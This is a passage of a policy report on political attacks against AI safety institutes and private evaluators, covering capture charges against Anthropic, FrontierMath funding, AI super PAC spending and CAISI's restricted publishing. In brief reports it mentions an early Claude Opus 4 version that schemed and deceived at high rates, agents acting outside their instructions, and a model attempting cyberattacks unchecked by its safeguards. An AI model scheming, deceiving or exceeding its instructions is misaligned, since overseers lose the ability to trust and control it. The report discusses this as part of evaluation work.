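An organization also has to decide whether a complaint is worth accommodating. *Disentangling institutional contestation by established powers* (Kruck, Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues, 2022) classifies attacks by whether the attacker objects to an organization's practices or rejects the principles behind it, and by whether the attacker claims to speak for its own country or for the whole world. The study examines the first Trump administration's public statements about four organizations and how the defenders replied.

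| Organization | The attack | The main response |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | Its practices harm poor countries | Cooperation on reform |
| NATO | Its practices cheat the United States | Bargaining, with each country stressing its own interests |
| UN Human Rights Council | Its principles fail human rights everywhere | A firm defence, with appeals to the United States to return |
| WTO | Its principles harm the United States | Open resistance and criticism of American motives |

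The World Bank's case shows why the distinction might matter, because an attack on the bank's practices gave both sides something to negotiate about. American officials complained that the bank still lent money to China when poorer countries needed it more. The bank's leaders conceded much of this and said such lending was already falling. Members then agreed to add $13 billion to the bank's capital and reform its lending, and China supported the deal.

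Kruck and colleagues present the four cases as illustrations, and they examined how people argued, not whether the organizations survived. The WTO received the most vigorous public defence of the four and still lost its appeals court.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of attack is under way. Kruck and colleagues classify the American campaign against the WTO as an attack on principles. Other WTO members treated it as a complaint about practices when they drafted the Walker principles, which the United States rejected.

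### The second Trump administration

Nearly all this research uses evidence from before 2025. In 2020 Debre and Dijkstra concluded that large organizations with substantial bureaucracies "are here to stay". *Trump's 'America First' approach has targeted international institutions*, a blog post based on the same study, suggested that such organizations might do better under Biden. The large organizations still exist, but the pressure on them has grown. Trump ordered a second exit from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, so the UNFCCC's success in his first term lasted only a few years. In January 2026 he ordered the government to stop participating in or funding 31 UN bodies, according to GZERO Media's *Can the UN survive what comes next?* (2026).

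Patrick and Zaritsky (2026) argue in *The UN Isn’t Declining. It’s Decomposing* that the United States is pulling the UN apart by supporting some of its functions and letting others wither, rather than rejecting the whole system. A study that recorded only whether the UN still exists would miss this.

Some researchers also doubt that other powerful states can take America's place. In *El retroceso de Estados Unidos ha puesto en jaque el orden liberal*, Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2026) think European leadership is unlikely to preserve a universal order of the kind Washington helped to build, and they see illiberal governments gaining ground in international forums. If they are right, a new leading state could save an organization but change what it stands for, and Heinkelmann-Wild's measure would still count that organization as resilient.

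These early judgements by informed observers carry less weight than a systematic study. But Heinkelmann-Wild's full test requires ten years of evidence after each withdrawal, so nobody can apply it to the 2025 exits until 2035.

### Candidate protective factors

In the table below, "moderate" means that a study of at least 100 cases supports the factor, and "weak" means that the evidence comes from a handful of cases. Nobody has tested experimentally whether any of these factors affects survival. For most of them, the factor and the survival may both result from government support, because governments give staff, powers and money to the organizations they already value.

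| Factor | Strength of evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 permanent staff | Moderate | Staff numbers are missing for many of the failed organizations |
| Binding rules and powers to monitor and enforce | Moderate | The evidence covers withdrawals by only one country |
| Many powerful members besides the attacker | Moderate | Belonging to an organization is not the same as paying for it or leading it |
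| Ability to work without the attacker | Moderate | The researcher judged this case by case, knowing the outcomes |
| Worldwide membership and a broad remit | Mixed | The two large studies disagree about membership |
| Several independent sources of money | Weak | One success story, with no failures for comparison |
| Active leaders with allies inside the attacking country | Weak | Three cases, and the allies may explain the result without the leaders |
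| Reform in response to complaints about practices | Weak | Four cases, which show how defenders replied but not whether reform saved anything |

Founders and member governments control most of the factors with the best evidence. An organization's own staff can do more about the last three, but they have to start early. The Population Fund and the UNFCCC both relied on supporters they had found after an earlier American cut or withdrawal.

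## The charges of capture and alarmism, and who makes them

AI safety institutes face conflicting complaints. Some critics, mostly on the right, accuse the safety movement of inventing dangers so that a few companies can control a new industry. Others, mostly on the left, think the institutes are already too close to those companies. Tougher testing would address the second complaint, but it would also confirm the first group's fears.

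Many of the attacks target companies and campaigners, above all Anthropic, and mention the institutes only in passing. They still hurt the institutes, because the case for having them rests on the same claims about AI's dangers that those companies and campaigners make.

### What would count as capture

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that established firms often want regulation. A rule that keeps newcomers out may be worth millions to each firm while costing each customer a few dollars, so the firms lobby hard and the customers barely notice. Later writers described how officials who rely on an industry for information, and perhaps for their next job, can come to share its views without anyone paying them to.

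Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them learned by working for a developer. Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, previously worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both a captured institute and a good one would hire such people, which makes capture hard to tell from expertise.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a stricter standard for charges of capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A critic should say what the public interest requires, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and helped cause it. Evidence that a firm likes a rule does not by itself meet any of these conditions, because a sensible rule can also benefit a firm.

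The most useful cases for judging capture are therefore those in which a company and the public want different things. It is evidence against capture if an institute publishes an awkward result just before a profitable release, or holds a friendly company to the same standard as a hostile one, while repeated silence or leniency in such cases is evidence of capture.

### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (404 Media, *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House "AI czar", replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes Sacks's claim that the company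 was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

Stigler's theory gives the charge of capture some support. Writing safety reports and hiring lawyers costs a large company roughly the same as a small one, so the small company bears a heavier burden relative to its size. Anthropic, worth nearly $1 trillion, could easily afford to comply with rules that might put a rival with 20 employees out of business. It also funds political advocacy for such rules.

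Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration on many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal a week later. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance, and that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Hoffman is a prominent Democratic donor, so his support probably persuaded few Republicans.

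Amodei's best point was that the main duties in SB 53, the California transparency law Anthropic had backed, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which leaves out nearly every startup. He added that Anthropic had little reason to harm startups because they were among its most important customers.

Sacks again alleged "regulatory capture" in response to the plan Amodei published on 30 November 2026, Axios reported in December. The plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs, let the government block dangerous training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, although in September OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and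 Elon Musk had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown.

Carpenter and Moss's standard gives a mixed result here. Anthropic openly intends to shape the law, but it is less clear whether it would gain at its rivals' expense. A wait that applied only to the most advanced labs would let others catch up, while one that applied to every lab equally would keep the leaders ahead. Anthropic also already has a 14-day version of the wait, according to *AI*, an investor's newsletter (Parekh 2026), so it would have less to change than a competitor without one.

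Other details point away from capture. Parekh describes the plan as a "federal floor, not a ceiling", so states could still pass stricter laws. A company that wanted regulation mainly to protect itself would be more likely to ask Congress to override the states. Nobody has shown that the plan would leave the public worse off, which is the most important part of the standard. Congress also hasn't passed the plan, so it hasn't yet changed policy in anyone's favor.

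The evidence supports a weaker charge than capture, that Anthropic lobbies for rules it could easily comply with. Showing capture would take further evidence, such as internal documents about shutting out rivals, a bill that made Anthropic's own methods the legal standard, or an institute that cleared Anthropic's models on evidence it would reject from xAI.

In September 2026, Sacks said that labs worried about the pace of AI could slow down without asking the government for anything, and that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline them (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). This approach would remove the suspicion of self-dealing. But a lab that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't, which is why the labs want a rule. Liability also works best when a court can identify the harm and the culprit afterwards,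 which may be impossible if, for example, an anonymous attacker uses a model to release a pathogen.

### The charge that the risks are exaggerated

In September 2026, David Sacks told CBS News, "I think this is becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). The same week, he suggested that major players were stoking fear for political reasons and that Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation, which had set off the latest debate, was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

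Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more careful version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world about as slowly as electricity did, because companies, hospitals and governments take decades to reorganize around a new tool. In their view, a model's score in a laboratory is a poor guide to the harm it will do, and society has time to build defences. They would rather strengthen those defences than restrict the technology.

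Sceptics can cite some past AI warnings as evidence of alarmism. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse. It released the full model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse by then. People can now run far more capable models at home.

However, a failed warning about one model doesn't settle whether a warning about the next one is right. In the UK institute's December 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the test network, which no model could have done a year earlier. The network had no active defenders, so Narayanan and Kapoor's main point still stands. But the finding is hard to call panic because it is a measurement, and the dispute is about what follows from it.

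Institutes can make themselves less open to the charge of alarmism by publishing dull results as readily as frightening ones. A body that announces only new dangers will look alarmist even if each announcement is accurate. The US institute cannot easily defend itself this way while most of its reviews stay inside the government.

### The charge of censorship and partisanship

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made this charge against the US institute when he renamed it in June 2025. He said that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" for far too long.

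He had some evidence for the charge. The Biden administration's AI policy addressed discrimination, misinformation and diversity alongside security, and NIST's risk management framework for companies covered some of the same topics. A Republican could reasonably suspect that an agency with views on misinformation would develop views on political speech. Testing safeguards also means checking whether a model refuses certain requests, so somebody has to decide which requests it should refuse.

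The institute's tests make the charge look weak. Its first published evaluations, which it carried out with the British in late 2024, covered biology, hacking, software development and whether users could get round the safeguards. Testing whether a model will help someone break into a computer network has very little to do with what it may say about immigration. The charge fits parts of the wider Biden programme much better than the institute.

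Conservatives have also called Anthropic's models "woke", and the company has promised the Trump administration that they aren't. The structure and spending of Public First, the main political network in favour of AI safeguards, suggest that safety advocacy isn't a front for one party. The network has an arm for each party, and in 2026 it spent $960,000 on a Republican in an Alabama House primary and $263,000 on Senator Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

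### Shared staff, funders and friends

Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon published the best-known version of the network charge in October 2023. He found that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, was funding, through another group, more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money. Many effective altruists rank AI among the greatest dangers to humanity.

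The personal ties are real and close. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. The grant notice disclosed that Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works. Christiano founded the research group that METR grew out of, and in 2024 he became head of AI safety at the US institute.

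Outsiders are right to be suspicious if the same small circle funds the research, builds the models, tests them and advises the government. Its members may share mistakes that none of them can see, and they may find it awkward to embarrass one another.

The usual reply is that the field was tiny until recently, so the people who worried about AI in 2015 were bound to know each other. This is true, but it explains the ties and doesn't make them harmless. A better reply is that members of this circle disagree publicly about important things, including whether Anthropic should exist. The most convincing reply would be a record of evaluators reporting findings that their friends and funders disliked.

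### Private evaluators as a test case

Private evaluators are a good place to look for such a record because they have fewer protections than a government body. They depend on funders for money and on the companies they examine for access.

METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help, relies mainly on donations. Its largest early grant, about $17 million in 2024, came through the Audacious Project, a fund with several donors. Apollo Research started with charitable grants, including one from Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI tracks trends in computing power and runs difficult benchmarks, standard problem sets for comparing models. Open Philanthropy has been its main funder, and Epoch also takes commissions.

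| Evaluator | Main source of money | What it needs from AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Early access to models, free usage, sometimes internal information |
| Apollo Research | Began with charitable grants | Early access to models, including their private reasoning |
| Epoch AI | Grants and commissions | Access to models, some of it before release |

Access can bias an evaluator as much as money can. When METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had required review and approval of the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. That disclosure allowed readers to discount the report if they wished.

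There is some evidence that Apollo is independent. In 2025 it tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that the model schemed and deceived at high rates, and advised against releasing that version. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model. But Apollo has also worked with OpenAI on training models not to scheme, so it helps fix the products of companies whose work it judges. Auditors in other industries usually have to keep those jobs separate.

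The clearest failure came at Epoch. In November 2024 it launched FrontierMath, a collection of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved over 25% of them, when earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch disclosed only then that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, which some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

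OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch kept a separate set that OpenAI couldn't see. Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the arrangement until around the time of the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch had made a mistake and said it should have bargained harder for the right to tell its contributors.

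Nobody has shown that OpenAI cheated. In April 2025 Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below what OpenAI, its funder, had advertised. OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different set of problems, which could explain the gap innocently. Still, an evaluator controlled by its funder would be unlikely to publish that figure.

So Epoch's later conduct was better than its contract. The dispute showed that an honest evaluator can lose trust by hiding a payment, even one that changed nothing, because outsiders cannot check its motives and must rely on what it discloses. It also showed that a verbal promise is a poor safeguard for a test whose value depends on secrecy. Any institute that relies on private evaluators also takes on this risk and would be wise to demand written terms and publish them.

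### The charge that institutes serve industry

Heidy Khlaaf is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group that favours strict regulation. In February 2025, when the UK institute changed its name and announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, she warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would pass military AI systems before they were ready. She argued that evaluation "must be insulated from industry partnerships."

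Her colleague Amba Kak thinks public fear has made it impossible for companies to oppose every rule, so they try to write the rules instead. In AI Now Institute's *AI giants go on charm offensive to avert public backlash*, she says of their strategy, "It's to place yourself in the driver's seat". Sacks says something similar about Anthropic, but he concludes that there should be fewer rules, while Kak concludes that companies should have less say in them.

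A letter that OpenAI sent to Governor Gavin Newsom in 2025, while California was debating SB 53, gives Kak's argument some support. According to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that supported the bill, OpenAI asked Newsom to waive the bill's requirements for companies that do evaluation work with the federal government. OpenAI says it only offered comments on harmonizing the bill with other standards. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, spoke publicly of a single federal approach, perhaps through the US institute. Under such a waiver, developers could have avoided a binding law by making a voluntary agreement with the institute, which would have made the institute popular with them for the reason AI Now fears.

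The American and British institutes depend on the companies' consent, so they would have little to test if they followed Khlaaf's demand for insulation from industry today. Insulating them would require legal powers like those of the EU AI Office, and her demand makes good sense as a case for granting such powers.

Critics also say that safety bodies neglect harms already happening. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models made this criticism of an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted attention on exploited workers, mass data theft and the concentration of power, and thought talk of future superhuman minds distracted from these problems.

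Critics are largely right that the institutes concentrate on hacking, weapons and loss of control. Whether that is a fault depends on who else is dealing with other harms. Courts, labour inspectors and privacy regulators already handle many present harms, though often badly, while almost nobody else in government can test a model's ability to design a virus. But the narrow focus leaves the institutes with few allies among the unions and civil rights groups that might otherwise defend them.

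### Money in the 2026 elections

Much of the organized opposition to AI regulation works through super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Before the 2026 midterms, AI companies and their leaders gave over $180 million to super PACs and groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

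Donors funded both sides. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are among its largest donors. The group has described its opponents as a "vast force" trying to slow AI.

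Public First began some months later to counter it. Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC on that side (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*). Anthropic has given millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money doesn't go to elections. The condition has some value, but the donations can still free up other money for elections.

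Leading the Future copies the approach of the cryptocurrency industry, which built a huge campaign fund to frighten legislators. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes one tactic, in which a super PAC gives modest sums to candidates who are certain to win, rewarding its friends and producing an impressive win rate. Fairshake, the main crypto network, backed the winner in all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite but in only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

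AI money had a similarly poor year in the races that were in doubt:

| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores from Leading the Future; about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost to Micah Lasher |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
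| Colorado 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans from Public First | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques from Public First, in the primary | Marques lost in November |

(White puts the South Carolina sum lower, at nearly $4.1 million.)

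The New York primary mattered most. Bores had co-written his state's AI safety law, and Leading the Future targeted him as a warning to others. The super PAC helped defeat him, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry gained little from the $8 million it spent. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

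The networks then became much more cautious. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, but that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance experts told him that the groups had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

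Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most Republicans whom either AI network supported lost with the rest of their party. AI money couldn't overcome a strong national swing, but the results aren't evidence that voters rejected the candidates over AI, or that the money will fail to buy influence with the many winners in safe races who took it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025). Most of them had criticized OpenAI's plan to become a more conventional for-profit company. OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit over that plan from Elon Musk, a co-founder who is now a competitor.

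Encode, which has three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. A sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to Calvin at home one evening as he sat down to dinner with his wife. The demands appear in full in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, a newsletter very hostile to OpenAI's conduct. Several concerned links with Musk or with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Musk had reportedly tried to bring into a bid for OpenAI. Others went much further, and asked for:

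- the name of every Encode funder, with dates and amounts
- all documents about OpenAI's governance and any change to it
- all documents about SB 53 or its potential effect on OpenAI.

Tyler Johnston, the only employee of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, received similar demands in Oklahoma in August. He wrote that he would have replied "man I wish" if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him. He says neither he nor his organization had any part in Musk's case.

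OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the subpoenas a routine step in litigation. He said that Encode had entered the case on Musk's side without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He also said that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and he denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told a newspaper that the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers held stakes in its rivals, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

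The question about funding was legitimate, because the public would have wanted to know if Musk had secretly paid for a campaign against a competitor. But the groups denied any link, and OpenAI's reasons for suspicion were sometimes very weak. It suspected one group partly because the group's chair lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The company's owners had named it after the street's former name.

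Kwon's explanation also doesn't account for the breadth of the demands. OpenAI hardly needed Encode's files to learn about its own governance, and a request for everything about a pending bill would have exposed a small group's conversations with legislators during the debate. In late August a federal magistrate judge temporarily blocked further OpenAI requests about Musk's bid and Meta's role (Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*).

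Some people inside OpenAI also objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great", though he thought he might be risking his career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was "out to get us" but warned against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

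The subpoenas seem to have achieved little. Encode objected to handing over its private communications, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Newsom signed SB 53. But the recipients had to find lawyers and lost time in the weeks when regulators were weighing OpenAI's restructuring. No one has proven that OpenAI meant to intimidate them, but a company could use the same method against a smaller private evaluator, and few evaluators could afford a long legal fight.

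### Coordination, lobbying and disagreement

The election spending is the best-documented coordination in this dispute. Donors in both networks openly pooled their money, hired staff and chose targets together. Such coordination is common in American politics and generally legal. However, Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

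The subpoenas are documented too, but only one company issued them. It used legal power against critics, which is more serious than an angry post. OpenAI's letter to Newsom and Anthropic's support for SB 53 were ordinary lobbying. AI Now's statements are plain disagreement, and so is most of what Narayanan and Kapoor write.

It is harder to tell whether Sacks's remarks were part of an organized campaign. He spoke in 2025 as a White House official, so his words carried a threat that a columnist's would not. But he and Leading the Future could both dislike state AI laws without coordinating. People who want the same thing often act at the same time, so the same caution applies to Sacks's suggestion that someone orchestrated Coxon's resignation and to OpenAI's suspicion that Musk was behind Encode.

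Little of this organized effort has targeted the institutes. The super PACs fought over candidates and state laws, and Kwon defended OpenAI partly by pointing out that it lets the American and British institutes test its models. The nearest thing to an official campaign against an institute is the accusation by Lutnick, the minister in charge of that institute.

### What American voters think

Politicians now argue about AI along party lines more than voters do. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey, about four in five Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Nearly nine in ten Democrats and almost four in five Republicans agreed. Most respondents also wanted independent experts to test AI systems, which is fairly close to what an AI safety institute does.

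The Pew Research Center found the same pattern later that year. About half of each party said they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but Republicans were more likely to trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. Just over half of them did, compared with little more than a third of Democrats. A Republican was president at the time, so the answers about trust may reflect opinions of him more than opinions of AI.

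Public attitudes toward AI hardened in 2026, mainly over data centres. Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed building one in their area, and in November voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Those votes concerned noise, water and electricity bills more than dangerous capabilities, so they are weak evidence that voters support model testing.

General support for safety rules also doesn't guarantee support for a particular agency. Probably few voters have heard of the US institute, and people with no opinion of an agency can quickly adopt the opinion of a politician they trust. Criticism from a government was especially persuasive in Dellmuth and Tallberg's experiment. The broad agreement in these polls could therefore shrink if one party's leaders attacked the institute.

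## The US institute from AISI to CAISSI

Lutnick's charge of censorship in June 2025 led to a new name for the US institute but changed little of its work. Most of the damage came between April and October 2026. The White House removed one director, and a second resigned. Officials told the institute to stop publishing its reports on models, and the administration made plans to move three of the institute's senior staff into the White House. Over the same months, senior officials became far more interested in the institute's work.

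### Founding and first tests

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required NIST to write guidelines for testing powerful models. Two days later, during the British summit, the Commerce Department announced that NIST would house an AI Safety Institute. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024.

In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its British counterpart that autumn, then OpenAI's o1 in December, and published both results. These reports matter for what came later because they showed the public how named American models had performed. In November the Commerce and State departments hosted the first meeting of an international network of institutes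 in San Francisco, according to NIST.

### A new administration and a new name

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The institute could stay open because the Commerce Department had the authority to keep it running without the order. But the revocation ended the requirement that developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government, which was the closest thing the United States had to compulsory disclosure.

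Kelly left the institute in February. The same month, the administration excluded it from an AI summit in Paris, and news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires. Nearly everyone at the institute was a recent hire. In March, according to Wired, NIST sent the institute's outside research partners a new agreement that no longer mentioned "AI safety" or "AI fairness" and asked for work on reducing "ideological bias".

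At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft press release under which the institute would keep largely the same duties, including its international work. On 3 June, Lutnick announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Besides complaining about censorship, Lutnick justified the change by saying that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial systems secure, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. He also promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards," but the institute's guidelines were voluntary and had never limited anyone.

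Much of the institute's work continued under the new name. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) noted that CAISI would continue testing models and writing guidance. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan gave it more tasks, including checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that September. It also helped American companies. In 2025 its staff found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. By early 2026 CAISI had also agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, test AI before agencies use it.

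For most of a year, the institute looked like a small technical office that had survived a change of government but had to drop the word "safety" from its name.

### Burns, Fall and the May agreements

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company at first gave it only to selected organizations, which would use it to look for security holes in important software. People who had paid little attention to CAISI suddenly cared who in government could test such a model and who would hear the results.

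That month Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI. The White House removed him after four days, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Earlier in the year the government had labelled the company a supply chain risk because it would not let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Whoever chose Burns knew where he had worked. It is fair to object that he would have tested a former employer's models, but the usual remedy is to keep an official out of decisions about that employer.

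In early May, soon after Chris Fall succeeded him, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios reported that Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. Later that month the Commerce Department removed the description of the three agreements from its website without explanation. CAISI continued to test models, so the agreements presumably survived.

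### The June order

The White House was preparing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It invited the heads of the main AI companies to a signing on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some were already on their way. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, by then the former AI czar, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review of new models would become a licensing system. The draft explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, and Frazier and Rozenshtein thought it would mostly have added coordination to the testing that CAISI already did.

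Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. It lets developers give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days.

The order also gave the most sensitive part of the work to other agencies. A letter to the White House from Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, summarizes this part of the order (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. They also decide which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The head of the NSA decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

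A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo, relaying the story, said the instruction came as officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. Some officials told the Journal that the order assigned a new group to do work that CAISI was already doing. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, called the president's AI agenda "a whole-of-government effort".

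The security argument has some merit. A detailed account of what a model can break into may help an attacker choose tools, and testers who use classified information cannot publish everything they learn. But an institute can publish a result without the method, as the British do.

### What the institute stopped publishing

CAISI published at least one report after the reported instruction, so the Associated Press went too far in November 2026 when it reported that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, a month after the reported instruction, and CAISI released it on 17 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) at its launch. The model's general ability was close to that of an OpenAI model from December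 2025, about six months older.

A second report, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), followed on 23 July and tested a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 further tasks, it had to attack the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never gained full control of the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

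The institute has kept publishing since then. It posted an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. In October it issued guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the last of which is to share information about such incidents publicly. On 24 November the institute asked for public comments by 22 February 2027 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft about measuring how much AI helps people perform dangerous tasks.

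The institute has not published a report on a new American model. The GLM-5.2 report names two American models for comparison, but both were at least four months old. The text of the Kimi K3 report refers to the newest American models only as "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without identifying the companies that made them.

The June instruction probably did more to block reports that staff were preparing, or hoped to write, than to end a regular series. The institute's publication list shows no separate report on a named American model after the joint tests of 2024. The institute had continued to test American models, but under Trump its full public evaluations were of Chinese models.

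CAISI's latest evaluations also no longer include findings on Chinese propaganda, according to press reports. Under the Action Plan, CAISI was supposed to study Chinese models for party messaging and publish the results "as appropriate". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained about the omission in a letter published in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). The main findings on GLM-5.2 concern its capabilities and safeguards, which supports his complaint.

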